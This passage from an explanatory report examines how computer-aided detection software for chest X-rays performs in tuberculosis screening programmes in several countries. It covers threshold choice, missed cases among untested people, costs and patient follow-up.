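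These radiologists were writing routine reports on patients with symptoms, not screening for tuberculosis. About three in a thousand of the patients turned out to have the disease. Jiang and colleagues counted a report as positive only if its conclusion included a term such as "tuberculosis". A radiologist who described an infection in the upper lung and advised more tests would have counted as missing the case, even if the advice led to the diagnosis. Some of the 203 "missed" patients may well have had reports like that, since all got a laboratory diagnosis within six months. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison "inherently asymmetric" and say they do not mean it to show that software is better than radiologists.

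The counting rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* covers a project in Jiangshan, another part of China, that X-rayed people aged 65 and over specifically to find tuberculosis. Over three years, radiologists flagged 46 of the 101 people with confirmed disease, and software flagged 84. The radiologists again flagged few X-rays, about 1% compared with the software's 12%. In 2022 they flagged nearly three times the share they had in earlier years, and caught 55% of that year's cases.

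The next table sets human readers beside software. For Viet Nam it shows qXR, which had the fewest false alarms of the 12 products.

| Human reader | Cases caught by reader | People without TB cleared by reader | Cases caught by software | People without TB cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam, expert | 95.5% | 42.2% | 95.5% | 48.7% |
| Viet Nam, intermediate | 82.0% | 57.1% | 82.0% | 65.9% |
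| South Africa, expert, any abnormality | 85.6% | 49.8% | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| South Africa, expert, signs of active TB | 70.7% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| Yichang, routine reports naming TB | 25.6% | 99.3% | 83.9% | 85.7% |

In Viet Nam and South Africa, good software performs as well as human readers or somewhat better. In Yichang, the radiologists flagged one patient in 137 and the software flagged one in seven, so the figures don't show which reads X-rays better. Switching to software there would have meant following up about 81 more patients for each additional case found.

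Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the software read first and sending only the flagged images to radiologists, which would cut the number of X-rays they read by 85.5%. But if the radiologists judged those images as they had the first time, they would pick out the same 70 cases and dismiss the other 159. For tuberculosis, a laboratory can check the software's findings instead of a radiologist.

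### What the sputum test catches

Tuberculosis screening is well suited to replacing human readers with software because the software only has to judge whether an X-ray suggests tuberculosis, and a sputum test can check every positive result. Sputum tests such as Xpert don't rely on the X-ray, so an old scar that the software mistakes for active disease won't necessarily cause a false positive in the laboratory. The check isn't fully independent, however, because the software has trouble with X-rays of people who have had tuberculosis, and Codlin and colleagues note that Xpert can also give false positives for many months after successful treatment.

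Scott and colleagues modelled what the sputum test would achieve among 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis:

| Who gives sputum | Sputum tests | Ill people found | Ill people missed | People wrongly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 35 | 198 |
| People above a CAD4TB score of 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 41 | 109 |
| People above a score of 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| People above a score of 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

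At the lowest threshold, the software wrongly flags 5,455 people, and the sputum test clears all but 109 (2%) of them. Those 109 still outnumber the 59 people whose tuberculosis the programme finds, because only 1% of those screened have tuberculosis.

About ten of the 100 ill people never take the sputum test, because the software clears them. Another 31 or so reach the test and get a false negative there. The model finds the combined yield by multiplying the two sensitivities:

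0.904 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59

This assumes that the two tests miss people independently. If both tend to miss early disease, some of the ten would have tested negative anyway, and the programme would lose fewer than six cases (the difference between 65 and 59) by using the software.

Losing six cases can be acceptable because the software nearly halves the number of sputum tests and cuts the cost of each case found and treated from $4,698 to $3,745. A programme with only 10,000 test cartridges could screen about 18,000 people instead of 10,000 and find about 106 cases instead of 65, if it could pay for the extra X-rays. This is a strong argument for the software, but the benefit goes to the additional people screened, not to the patients whom the software wrongly clears.

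Better confirmatory tests help only the patients whom the software flags. WHO's *Tuberculosis* guidance describes battery-powered instruments that give a result in about 30 minutes, which makes it easier for a remote clinic to confirm a flag on the same day. WHO puts sensitivity at 71.4% for molecular tests on tongue swabs, which spare patients from coughing up sputum.

### What happened to patients in Malawi

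*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the PROSPECT trial, which measured effects on patients instead of accuracy. At a city clinic in Blantyre, the researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to one of three groups. The first got the clinic's usual care, the second was also offered an HIV test, and the third was offered the HIV test and a chest X-ray read by an older version of CAD4TB. Patients whose X-rays scored 45 or more gave sputum for an Xpert test. The rest went back to wait for a nurse or clinical officer, who could still order a sputum test.

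Of the 448 patients who completed the X-ray, 305 scored above the threshold. Staff tested sputum from 279 of these and found tuberculosis in 12, all of whom started treatment. After 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had begun treatment, compared with five in usual care and eight in the HIV-testing group. The median wait was one day with the X-ray and 11 days with usual care.

Patients in the X-ray group started treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87), but part of that difference could be due to the HIV testing they were also offered. Comparing them with the group offered only the HIV test isolates the effect of the X-ray and software. That ratio was 1.89 (interval 0.80 to 4.46), which is compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit.

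To find missed cases, the researchers also collected sputum at day 56 from participants in all three groups, whatever their scores had been. They found two people with undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis in the X-ray group, two in usual care and four in the HIV-testing group. Deaths were similar too, at four, three and three respectively. The researchers had expected 17% of participants to start treatment, but only between 1% and 3% did, so the trial was much too small to detect a difference in deaths or missed cases.

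Adding the X-ray and HIV test cost about $20 per participant, or $4,620 for each year of healthy life gained. The researchers estimated zero chance that this was good value for Malawi, even at a cut-off of $1,200 per healthy year, but they counted only the first eight weeks, and some benefits would come later. The software also saved few sputum tests, because it flagged 68% of the people it scored.

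PROSPECT didn't fully test replacing human readers with software either, because a radiologist elsewhere read every X-ray for safety. Staff phoned patients with abnormal findings and asked them to return. MacPherson and colleagues doubt that this affected who started tuberculosis treatment, because most treatment began within days. But the radiologist was also checking for diseases that CAD4TB does not screen for, so the trial can't show what happens to patients with those diseases when only the software reads the X-ray.

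### How many programmes use the software

Uptake was modest in the first year after the recommendation. Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, surveyed national tuberculosis programmes between December 2021 and March 2022. Sixty countries, which together have 82% of the world's cases, replied. Of the 42 that screened with chest X-rays, 14 used the software, and four of those used it for most of their screening. Another 15 had no plans to introduce it under their current strategy. The barriers programmes named most often were cost, poor infrastructure and unreliable connections. Thirteen said they already had enough radiologists, and 11 had never heard of the software.

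Those answers are more than four years old, and the price has fallen since. Under agreements that CHAI announced in July 2026, the makers of CAD4TB and Genki charge public and non-profit buyers $2,500 to $2,850 a year for each X-ray machine, down from $7,000 to $12,000. The fee covers unlimited images, so the cost per person falls as a machine is used more. A mobile team that X-rays 20,000 people a year would pay about 13 cents a person, and a rural clinic that X-rays 500 would pay at least $5. Even the lower fee may be hard to keep paying. CHAI says that many earlier licences have expired just as donors are cutting back, and most of the low-income countries in the survey relied mainly on foreign donors to pay for screening.

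Most programmes also do not put remote regions first. When Macpherson and colleagues asked countries which groups mattered most for screening, 23% ranked people in remote areas as a low priority, a larger share than for any other group. Among countries with a high burden of tuberculosis, however, 62% called remote communities a high priority.

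## Uganda: choosing the threshold, and the missed cases nobody sees

When a tuberculosis programme lets software read its X-rays, false alarms show up as negative sputum tests, but missed cases go uncounted because nobody tests the people who score below the threshold. In a large Ugandan study, the estimate of the software's accuracy depended heavily on a guess about those untested people.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, by Joowhan Sung and colleagues, covers 22 months of screening in peri-urban and rural areas around Kampala. Teams put up tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs and invited anyone aged 15 or over who was not already on tuberculosis treatment. They took X-rays with a portable machine, and Qure.ai's qXR gave each image a score from 0 to 1. The teams asked everyone who scored above the threshold for sputum, and a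 local health facility ran an Xpert test on it. The threshold was initially 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation. The researchers lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly to use available laboratory capacity.

Of the 52,835 people with a score, 8,949 scored 0.1 or more, and 7,219 of these had a valid sputum result. Most of the 1,730 without a valid result either came in the early months, when the threshold was higher, or gave no sputum. Xpert was positive for 382 people, but for 81 of them it found only a trace of the bacterium, a result of uncertain significance according to *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis among adults*.

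### The 43,886 people without a sputum test

The remaining 43,886 people scored below 0.1, and the teams did not ask them for sputum. About 41% of them reported at least one symptom of tuberculosis, and 6,681 had been coughing for two weeks or more. A nurse going by symptoms might have tested many of them.

To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had to assume how many of these people were ill. They chose 0.1%, citing data from another Ugandan study that tested everyone's sputum. If *p* is the share of low scorers who have tuberculosis, then:

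sensitivity = 382 / (382 + *p* × 43,886)

| Share of low scorers with tuberculosis | People missed | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 22 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 90% |
| 0.2% | 88 | 81% |
| 0.3% | 132 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 219 | 64% |

Sung and colleagues tried assuming that anywhere from 0.05% to 0.3% of low scorers were ill. Their own calculation, which leaves out the early months, gives almost the same results, with a sensitivity of 89.9% at 0.1% and 74.5% at 0.3%. WHO wants a sensitive screening test to catch at least 90% of cases, so qXR roughly meets that standard if one low scorer in a thousand is ill but falls well short if three are.

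The 0.3% is Uganda's national prevalence of tuberculosis. The true share among people with almost normal X-rays could be higher, although they ought to be healthier than average, so the table goes up to 0.5%. The national figure comes from a survey in 2014 and 2015 in which, as *Accuracy and Incremental Yield of the Chest X-Ray in Screening for Tuberculosis* describes, only people with a long cough, an abnormal X-ray or no X-ray at all were asked for sputum. It therefore missed anyone who was ill with a normal X-ray and no long cough. The Kampala teams also picked neighbourhoods where they expected a lot of tuberculosis. Among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.19, the lowest group tested, the share was 0.8%.

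### What studies find when they test everyone

In *Screening for asymptomatic tuberculosis among adults with household exposure to pulmonary tuberculosis* (2025), Mendelsohn, Mulenga and colleagues followed 979 South African adults who had recently shared a home with a tuberculosis patient or spent hours with one every week. They asked everyone for sputum, whatever the X-ray showed, and found tuberculosis in 51 people, 42 of whom had no symptoms. The investigators read the X-rays themselves and saw signs of tuberculosis in 31 of the 50 people with the disease who had been X-rayed (62%). Of the 792 people whose X-rays showed no sign of tuberculosis, 19 (2.4%) had it.

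Ten earlier studies that tested everyone give a similar average, 62.4%. WHO's guidelines rely on a much higher figure for X-rays, 94.7%. It comes mainly from national surveys that, like Uganda's, did not test everyone.

These results do not carry over directly to Uganda. People who live with a patient are at much higher risk, and Mendelsohn and colleagues also grew bacteria from the sputum, which found 13 cases that Xpert had not confirmed. Software with a low threshold may also pick up fainter signs than a person looking for typical tuberculosis would. Results from the ten earlier studies also range widely, from 25% to 97%. Still, qXR's sensitivity in Uganda would fall to about 62% if just one in 190 low scorers were ill, and the study does not rule that out.

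Some of the people missed would recover without treatment. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite models in which half of those with symptom-free tuberculosis never develop symptoms, while the other half stay infectious and may become seriously ill. They also note that two trials of screening by symptoms and X-ray failed to reduce new tuberculosis cases, but a trial in Viet Nam that tested everyone's sputum succeeded. The missed cases might explain the difference, although the trials took place in different countries.

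### Leaving the untested out

Some researchers avoid guessing by calculating accuracy only from people who had a sputum test, but this introduces a different error, called verification bias. In Uganda, 327 of the 382 people with a positive test scored 0.5 or more, so among tested people the software's sensitivity at that threshold was 86%. Its specificity was only about 66%. When Sung and colleagues included the low scorers and assumed that 0.1% of them were ill, sensitivity fell to 79% and specificity rose to 95%. This bias probably explains much of the gap between Uganda and the South African communities studied by Scott and colleagues, where CAD4TB's specificity was only 45% at 90% sensitivity.

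Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, compared six ways of handling the untested in a national survey in Lesotho. The survey had X-rays for 17,070 people but a clear sputum result for only 5,214, of whom 142 had tuberculosis. With CAD4TB's threshold at 13 out of 100, three of the methods gave these results:

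| Treatment of people without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them all as healthy | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Predict each person's result from their other data | 79.2% | 74.3% |

The researchers recommend counting untested people as healthy. They argue that the prediction method overestimates the number of cases because it assumes that people with normal X-rays and no symptoms are similar to those who qualified for a test. They estimate that the survey missed only about five cases among people who did not qualify.

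That estimate assumes that X-rays find about 95% of cases whether or not the person has symptoms. Mendelsohn and colleagues found 89% in people with symptoms and 56% in people without, though only nine of their patients had symptoms. At 56%, the Lesotho survey would have missed about 61 people instead of five. The survey's field readers had instructions to flag anything doubtful, so they probably missed fewer than 61, but five looks too low.

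Kenya's 2016 survey had the same gap. Of the 61,848 people whose X-rays the software could score, 14.5% had sputum results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* addresses this with a statistical model that allows for errors in every test and uses all the results together to estimate who is likely to be ill. Such a model still needs assumptions about people who had no sputum test.

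### Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1

Sung and colleagues give figures for both ends of the range they used:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People to test per 10,000 screened | 538 | 1,694 |
| Sensitivity if 0.1% of low scorers are ill | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| Sensitivity if 0.3% of low scorers are ill | 65.6% | 74.5% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 83.6% |

The lower threshold triples the number of sputum tests and raises sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Changing the assumption about people with low scores shifts the sensitivity estimate by 13 to 15 points, which is more than the lower threshold adds.

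The extra tests also find cases less often. At scores above 0.5, the laboratory found one case for every eight tests. At scores between 0.1 and 0.49, it ran about 4,590 tests and found 55 cases, or one for every 83 tests. In the lowest part of that range, it found one for every 127. At $13 a test, the price WHO uses for planning, those 55 cases cost an average of about $1,100 each in tests.

### Separate thresholds by age and sex

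With a single threshold, the same score counts as equally worrying in everyone. In Uganda, men were about four times as likely as women to have a positive test. People over 40 were no more likely than younger people to have tuberculosis, but they were almost three times as likely to score 0.1 or more, probably because many had other lung conditions or old scars.

Sung and colleagues therefore looked for the score in each group at which 2% of people would test positive. These scores were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. They compared these four thresholds with a single threshold of 0.65, which would send the same share of healthy people for testing. The four thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, and the single threshold caught 75.0%.

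Among the roughly 426 ill people in the study, that gain means finding about eight more cases. It only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and when the researchers set the thresholds at 1% instead of 2%, the gain was slightly smaller and not significant. Thresholds set by age alone did no better than a single threshold. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same people they had used to choose them, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

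This method puts older women at a disadvantage. An older woman who scored 0.8 would go home without a test, while a young man who scored 0.5 would get one. The method finds the most cases for a given number of tests, but it doesn't give every ill person the same chance of being found. In Lesotho, Vanobberghen and colleagues found that a single threshold tended to catch a smaller share of ill women than of ill men, by as much as 30 percentage points at some scores. Higher thresholds for women would widen that gap.

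### WHO's calibration study

No threshold works everywhere. Researchers found that version 7 of CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 5 in South Africa, 13 in Lesotho and 50 at screening centres in Bangladesh, where nearly everyone had symptoms. The Stop TB Partnership warns that X-ray equipment and software updates can also shift the scores.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) explains how a programme can choose its own threshold. The team first decides whom the software will screen, since a city hospital and a rural village may need separate studies. It then X-rays everyone who comes and tests sputum from all of them, whatever the X-ray shows, so it doesn't have to guess the results of untested people. An online tool combines the software's scores with the laboratory results and lists the sensitivity,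 specificity, expected number of missed cases and cost of testing for every possible threshold. The team uses these figures to choose one.

The difficulty is the size of the study. To measure a sensitivity of *Se* to within five percentage points, the team needs this many people with tuberculosis:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / 0.05²

For an expected sensitivity of 90%, *n* is 138 people with tuberculosis. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the team would need to test 690 people to find that many, at a cost of about $9,000. In a community where 0.5% have it, the team would need to test 27,600 people, for about $360,000. WHO also gives the example of a country with a prevalence of 0.3% and an expected sensitivity of 50%, where about 128,000 people would be needed. It accepts that the cost may be prohibitive where fewer than 1% of people are ill, which probably includes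 many of the villages where programmes would most like to use the software.

A cheaper design uses stored X-rays from 138 known patients and 138 people who tested negative, but a threshold based on a clinic's known patients may be too high for screening in a village. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists three less demanding strategies. The simplest is called "set and forget", and the other two adjust the threshold as results come in.

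### How a team in Manila chose its threshold

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes one such adjustment in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila where MSF ran an X-ray truck with the city's health department. Tondo is not remote, but its small laboratory is a limit that many rural programmes also face.

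Before the team introduced CAD4TB, its radiologists sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test because of their X-rays. The team ran the software on the same 641 images and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would flag as many people as the radiologists had, though not necessarily the same ones. The team hoped staff would accept the software more readily if the workload stayed the same. It set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

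The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could flag at most about 35% of those screened. In the first two weeks it flagged 33 of 88 people (37.5%), and the team raised the threshold to 28.

Eight months later, the team looked at people who had scored from 28, the existing threshold, to 31. Of the 473 who had given sputum, seven (1.5%) had tuberculosis. The team raised the threshold to 32, although the software was by then flagging fewer people than the laboratory could handle. The team estimated that this change would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases, or perhaps fewer, because people with symptoms gave sputum whatever their score. The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340.

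These estimates count only people who scored 28 or more. Only 53 people with scores from 24 to 27 gave sputum, and one of them had tuberculosis. That sample is far too small to show how many cases the team was missing below 28. The programme's reported sensitivity of over 95% is a share of only the cases it could detect.

### Who should decide how many missed cases are acceptable

Every threshold implies a ratio between *h*, the harm of a missed case, and *c*, the harm of an unnecessary test. Testing someone whose probability of being ill is *p* is worthwhile when:

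*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

At 2%, the level Sung and colleagues used to set their main thresholds by age and sex, this means treating a missed case as at least 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test. At 1%, it means at least 99 times as bad. In Tondo, the team stopped testing a group in which 1.5% were ill, as if a missed case were less than about 67 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Nobody there seems to have described the choice this way. It may well have been reasonable, but a ministry or a patient might have chosen a different number.

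WHO leaves the choice of threshold to the team that runs the programme, which knows its laboratory and budget and can adjust quickly when a machine breaks down. But the team has better information about the cost of false alarms than about the cost of missed cases. In WHO's worked example of a prison screening programme, the tool puts the cost of false alarms at the lowest threshold at $1,773,605 but gives no figure for missed cases, whose costs WHO calls "less concrete". A team under pressure to save money will therefore find it easier to defend a higher threshold.

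In Tondo, the researchers interviewed ten health workers and five other people from MSF and the national tuberculosis programme, but none of the residents being screened. Some staff were comfortable with missing a few cases because they expected patients whose symptoms persisted to come back. But staff also wanted fast laboratory results, because people in Tondo move so often that the programme could lose track of them during a delay. Patients who have moved away may not return to the same programme when their cough gets worse.

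The programme saves money when it tests fewer people, but patients and their families bear the harm of a missed case, which is a good reason not to let the programme choose the threshold alone. A health ministry could consult the communities to be screened and publish the largest share of cases it is willing to miss. Local teams would then choose thresholds within that limit and ask for more laboratory capacity if they could not meet it, much as the Tondo team bought two more Xpert machines. The ministry would also have to pay for sputum tests on some of the people the software clears, to check whether teams were keeping to the limit.

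## Lesotho and South Africa: village screening from X-ray to treatment

From September 2022 to September 2024, health teams in Lesotho and South Africa X-rayed about 20,000 adults close to their homes. The teams used software to decide who needed a sputum test for tuberculosis, and no radiologist routinely read the images. Eight weeks later, the teams checked whether the people they had diagnosed were on treatment. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, called TB TRIAGE+. Most studies of the software measure only its accuracy, but this trial also followed patients after the X-ray and shows where they dropped out.

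### Software alone against software with a blood test

An independent statistician randomly selected 182 villages in Butha-Buthe, a mostly rural district of Lesotho, and three neighbourhoods in Greater Edendale, a semi-rural area of South Africa. Adults could take part unless they were seriously ill, already on tuberculosis treatment or, in Lesotho, pregnant. No eligible adult who was at home refused. The analysis covers 20,023 people, of whom 23% had HIV and only 7.7% reported a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss.

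CAD4TB scored each X-ray, and anyone above the threshold gave sputum for an Xpert test. The researchers hoped to reduce the number of Xpert tests by adding a finger-prick blood test for C-reactive protein, which rises during infection and inflammation. Under this combined approach, people with very high X-ray scores went straight to the sputum test and people with very low scores went home. Everyone in between had the blood test, and only those with more than 5 mg of C-reactive protein per litre gave sputum. The teams applied both approaches to every participant, which let the researchers compare them directly.

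Among people with complete data, the two approaches together found 73 with tuberculosis. The software alone found 69 of them and the combination found 60. The blood test wrongly cleared 13 people but picked up four whose scores were too low for a sputum test under the software-only approach. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The loss was 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0), so the combination did not meet their standard.

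Combining the software with a blood test also cost more, at $7,486 for each case found, compared with $5,454 for the software alone. Harkare, Verjans and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, put the price of one software reading at $0.80, one blood test at $3.51 and one Xpert test at $10.51. The combination needed about 1,700 fewer Xpert tests, which saved roughly $18,000, but it required more than 6,600 blood tests, which cost about $23,000 before any extra staff and equipment.

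Giving everyone an Xpert test would have found more cases than the software did, at an estimated $6,961 per case. All these figures depend heavily on how common the disease is. If 1% of participants had been ill, the software-only approach would have cost $2,887 per case. Screening five times as many people in the same area would have made little difference to the cost per case.

### Why the researchers reset the thresholds

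The researchers chose their thresholds before the trial began, but found early in the fieldwork that the scores depended strongly on the X-ray machine. The South African team used a Fujifilm system on a trailer, and the Lesotho team used a portable machine, the Delft Light. Each machine shows the same lung in slightly different grey values, which changes the score.

The researchers based the new thresholds on older surveys that had used similar machines, so each site's threshold suited its equipment but came from the other country's population. The South African site's threshold came from Lesotho's 2019 national survey, which had used equipment like that at the site. Lesotho's came from a survey in rural South Africa, described in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, which had used the kind of machine that was now in Lesotho.

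The new thresholds were meant to catch about 90% of cases at both sites. Even so, the software flagged three times as large a share of people in Lesotho:

| | South Africa | Lesotho |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score | 6,985 | 12,724 |
| Above the threshold | 650 (9.3%) | 3,841 (30.2%) |
| Cases found by software alone | 31 | 41 |
| People flagged for each case | 21 | 94 |
| Median age | 35 | 46 |
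| Cost per case | $4,749 | $5,987 |

Judging by the trial's results, tuberculosis was no more common among the participants in Lesotho, so nearly all the extra flags were false alarms. Reither and colleagues say that the scores still followed different patterns in the two countries after the reset, and that the population's characteristics matter as well as the machine.

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of the software on images from five X-ray systems, including the two in the trial. To catch 90% of cases, the threshold had to be 28 with the portable Delft machine and 29 with the Fujifilm. But to clear 70% of the people without tuberculosis, it had to be 35 with the Delft and only 21 with the Fujifilm. This suggests that at a threshold in the high twenties, the portable machine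 would have produced more false alarms for about the same sensitivity.

Age may also have played a part, since the participants in Lesotho were older. Clearing 70% of healthy people required a threshold of 12 among those under 35 and 38 among those aged 60 or over. Participants in Lesotho were also much more likely to have worked as miners (9.5%, against 1.3% in South Africa), a job that can scar the lungs. But past tuberculosis, which also raises scores, was twice as common in South Africa.

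Nzimande and colleagues can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the country, because all the Fujifilm images came from South Africa and all the others from Lesotho. Some of their thresholds are also based on very few patients. The threshold score needed to catch 90% of cases ranged from 7 to 39 across the five systems, but the 39 is based on only 17 ill people.

False alarms were expensive in Lesotho. At $10.51 a test, sputum testing cost nearly $1,000 for each case found there and about $220 in South Africa, and this gap accounts for more than half of the difference in total cost per case. Travel was the other large expense, because the Lesotho team had to keep moving between small, scattered mountain villages. Vehicle hire took up more than a third of its budget.

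Software updates cause a similar problem. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 6 of CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 52, while version 7 did so at about 21. A clinic that installed the update and kept its old threshold would miss more cases, although the new version is more accurate. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, which compares 12 products, also reports large differences between versions.

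A programme therefore needs to check its threshold whenever it changes the machine or the software. But some sites lack the data and resources to do this, according to *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*. WHO recommends reusing images from an earlier survey, which takes few resources. Based on their experience, Reither and colleagues consider this appropriate only if the machines are identical or the scores follow a similar pattern.

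### Where patients dropped out

Most of the losses came before the X-ray. The teams listed 32,083 adults in the households they visited, and 11,618 of them (36%) were away. Men, who tend to have more tuberculosis than women, made up just over half of the adults missed but only 38% of the participants. Evening or weekend visits might have helped these people, but better software would not have.

The researchers then excluded 436 people because of technical problems with the X-ray machine or the image. Nearly all of them were in Lesotho, judging by the enrolment figures in *A high TB burden with a risk of HIV co-infection*, a web page from Swiss TPH, the institute that led the trial. Another 313 people in Lesotho and one in South Africa had no X-ray score but stayed in the analysis. Altogether, about one in 18 people who enrolled in Lesotho got no usable reading. If they were as likely to be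 ill as their neighbours, two or three of them had tuberculosis. Reither and colleagues don't explain why the two countries differed so much, but moving a portable machine between mountain villages may well have contributed.

Collecting sputum went better. Of the 5,405 people who needed a sputum test under either approach, 114 (2.1%) had no result. Forty-nine refused or left the study, 46 could not produce sputum, and 19 had no result for other reasons.

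For 35 people, Xpert found only a trace of the bacterium, a result that is hard to interpret. The trial did not count them as cases, but the teams sent them to a health facility for more tests. Twenty-one tested positive again and started treatment. Another seven started treatment without a second positive test, three were not on treatment by day 56, and four had no record of a referral. At least 60% of the trace results therefore led to a confirmed diagnosis, and a programme that ignored them would have missed those cases.

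Clear positive results can also be doubtful in people who feel well. The researchers cultured sputum from 48 people who had no symptoms but had a positive or trace result. The tuberculosis bacterium grew in 15 of the samples and did not grow in 31. Of the other two, one was contaminated and one grew a different mycobacterium. Some of the 31 people may have had early disease with very few bacteria in their sputum. Others may not have had active tuberculosis, in which case the confirmatory test had failed to correct a false positive from screening.

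The teams diagnosed 78 people from their first tests, including one through a urine test and one under the original thresholds. By day 56, 70 of them (90%) were on treatment. Four had a referral but had not started treatment, three had no record of a referral and one had refused to go. This is a good result for remote villages, and far better than at the clinic described earlier, where half the flagged patients never reached hospital. But the trial had staff to arrange referrals and check on patients, which an ordinary programme may not have.

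### Who was followed up

On day 56, the teams visited or phoned everyone with confirmed tuberculosis or a trace result, anyone who could not give sputum, and anyone whose symptoms or X-ray had worried the staff. They also contacted some people with HIV, such as those with advanced disease. They did not routinely contact people whom the software had cleared, or people with a high score but a negative sputum test.

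At the software-only threshold, CAD4TB cleared about 15,200 people. Around 900 of them gave sputum anyway because their C-reactive protein was raised, and four of these, or about one in 230, had tuberculosis that the software alone would have missed. The rest had lower C-reactive protein or very low scores, so they were probably healthier, but few of them were tested for tuberculosis. The total number of missed cases is therefore unknown, as it was in Uganda, so the software's sensitivity cannot be calculated as 69 out of 73.

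The teams reported no adverse events at either site, but they recorded such events only on the days of the screening visits. If the software wrongly cleared someone who became seriously ill a month later, the teams would not have counted the illness. They also planned to record incidental signs of other diseases, but the main results give no figures for them.

Staff could refer people on their own judgement, so the trial did not rely on the software alone. They suspected tuberculosis in 102 people without a positive test, 23 of them at least partly because of the X-ray. The teams reached 86 of the 102 on day 56, and none of those 86 had started tuberculosis treatment. Reither and colleagues think the count is too high, because staff often changed their minds after talking to a study doctor and did not always record the change. The results also don't show whether any of these people had another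 disease.

### Diseases that a tuberculosis score can miss

Some of the same researchers had found patients with other diseases in an earlier study at clinics in Lesotho and South Africa. A radiologist in Basel, Switzerland, read every X-ray remotely and saw abnormalities unrelated to tuberculosis in 6.6% of them. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* (Glaser, Bosman and colleagues, 2023) describes four of these patients.

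One was a 59-year-old woman with a cough and an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein in her lung, which can lead to a stroke or a brain abscess. CAD4TB scored her X-ray 16, well below the threshold of 28, so with the software alone she would have gone home without further tests. The other three scored above the threshold and tested negative on Xpert. They had air trapped around a lung, badly widened airways and what looked like balls of fungus in old lung cavities.

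CAD4TB's heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks suspicious areas, failed to mark the woman's abnormal blood vessels or the trapped air. The four patients show that a high score with a negative sputum test can be a sign of another serious disease, but they were chosen as examples, so they can't show how often this happens. Glaser and colleagues suggest that clinics consider referring such patients, depending on their symptoms.

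Some other products report a range of findings as well as a tuberculosis score. Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, tested three of these products on 517 abnormal X-rays from hospitals in Heidelberg, Germany. The patients had conditions such as lung cancer, heart failure and pneumonia, but not tuberculosis.

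| | INSIGHT CXR | qXR | DrAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the X-ray abnormal | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Found air around the lung | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Found fluid around the lung | 76% | 58% | 65% |
| Found an enlarged heart | 55% | 47% | 51% |
| Called normal, of 59 X-rays from patients with cancer in the lung | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Suggested tuberculosis | 24% | 29% | 2% |

The products were much better at detecting an abnormality than at identifying it. Sebastian and colleagues conclude that their findings ease ethical concerns about missing other diseases. That seems too optimistic, because none of the X-rays was normal and a program that called every image abnormal would have scored 100%. qXR also showed signs of overcalling, reporting pale patches in 68% of the images in which the radiologist saw none. The patients had a median age of 65 and had come to a specialist centre, so their disease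 may have been easier to see than that of younger people in a village.

The benefit also depends on which result a programme uses. DrAID suggested tuberculosis in only 12 of the 517 patients, which helps avoid unnecessary sputum tests. But a programme that used only the tuberculosis result would have sent home the other 505, who all had abnormal X-rays.

### A tent clinic in Malawi

During a tuberculosis survey in Blantyre, Malawi, radiographers with two years' training looked at 13,490 X-rays and judged 648 abnormal. They referred the 648 people to a physician, who held a clinic in a tent in the same neighbourhood the following week. A field worker phoned to remind them, but 261 (40%) did not come. *Pattern of abnormalities amongst chest X-rays of adults* (Twabi, Semphere and colleagues, 2021) compares how the radiographers, the physician and an older version of qXR classified X-rays from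 the 387 people who came and from 387 others whose X-rays the radiographers had judged normal.

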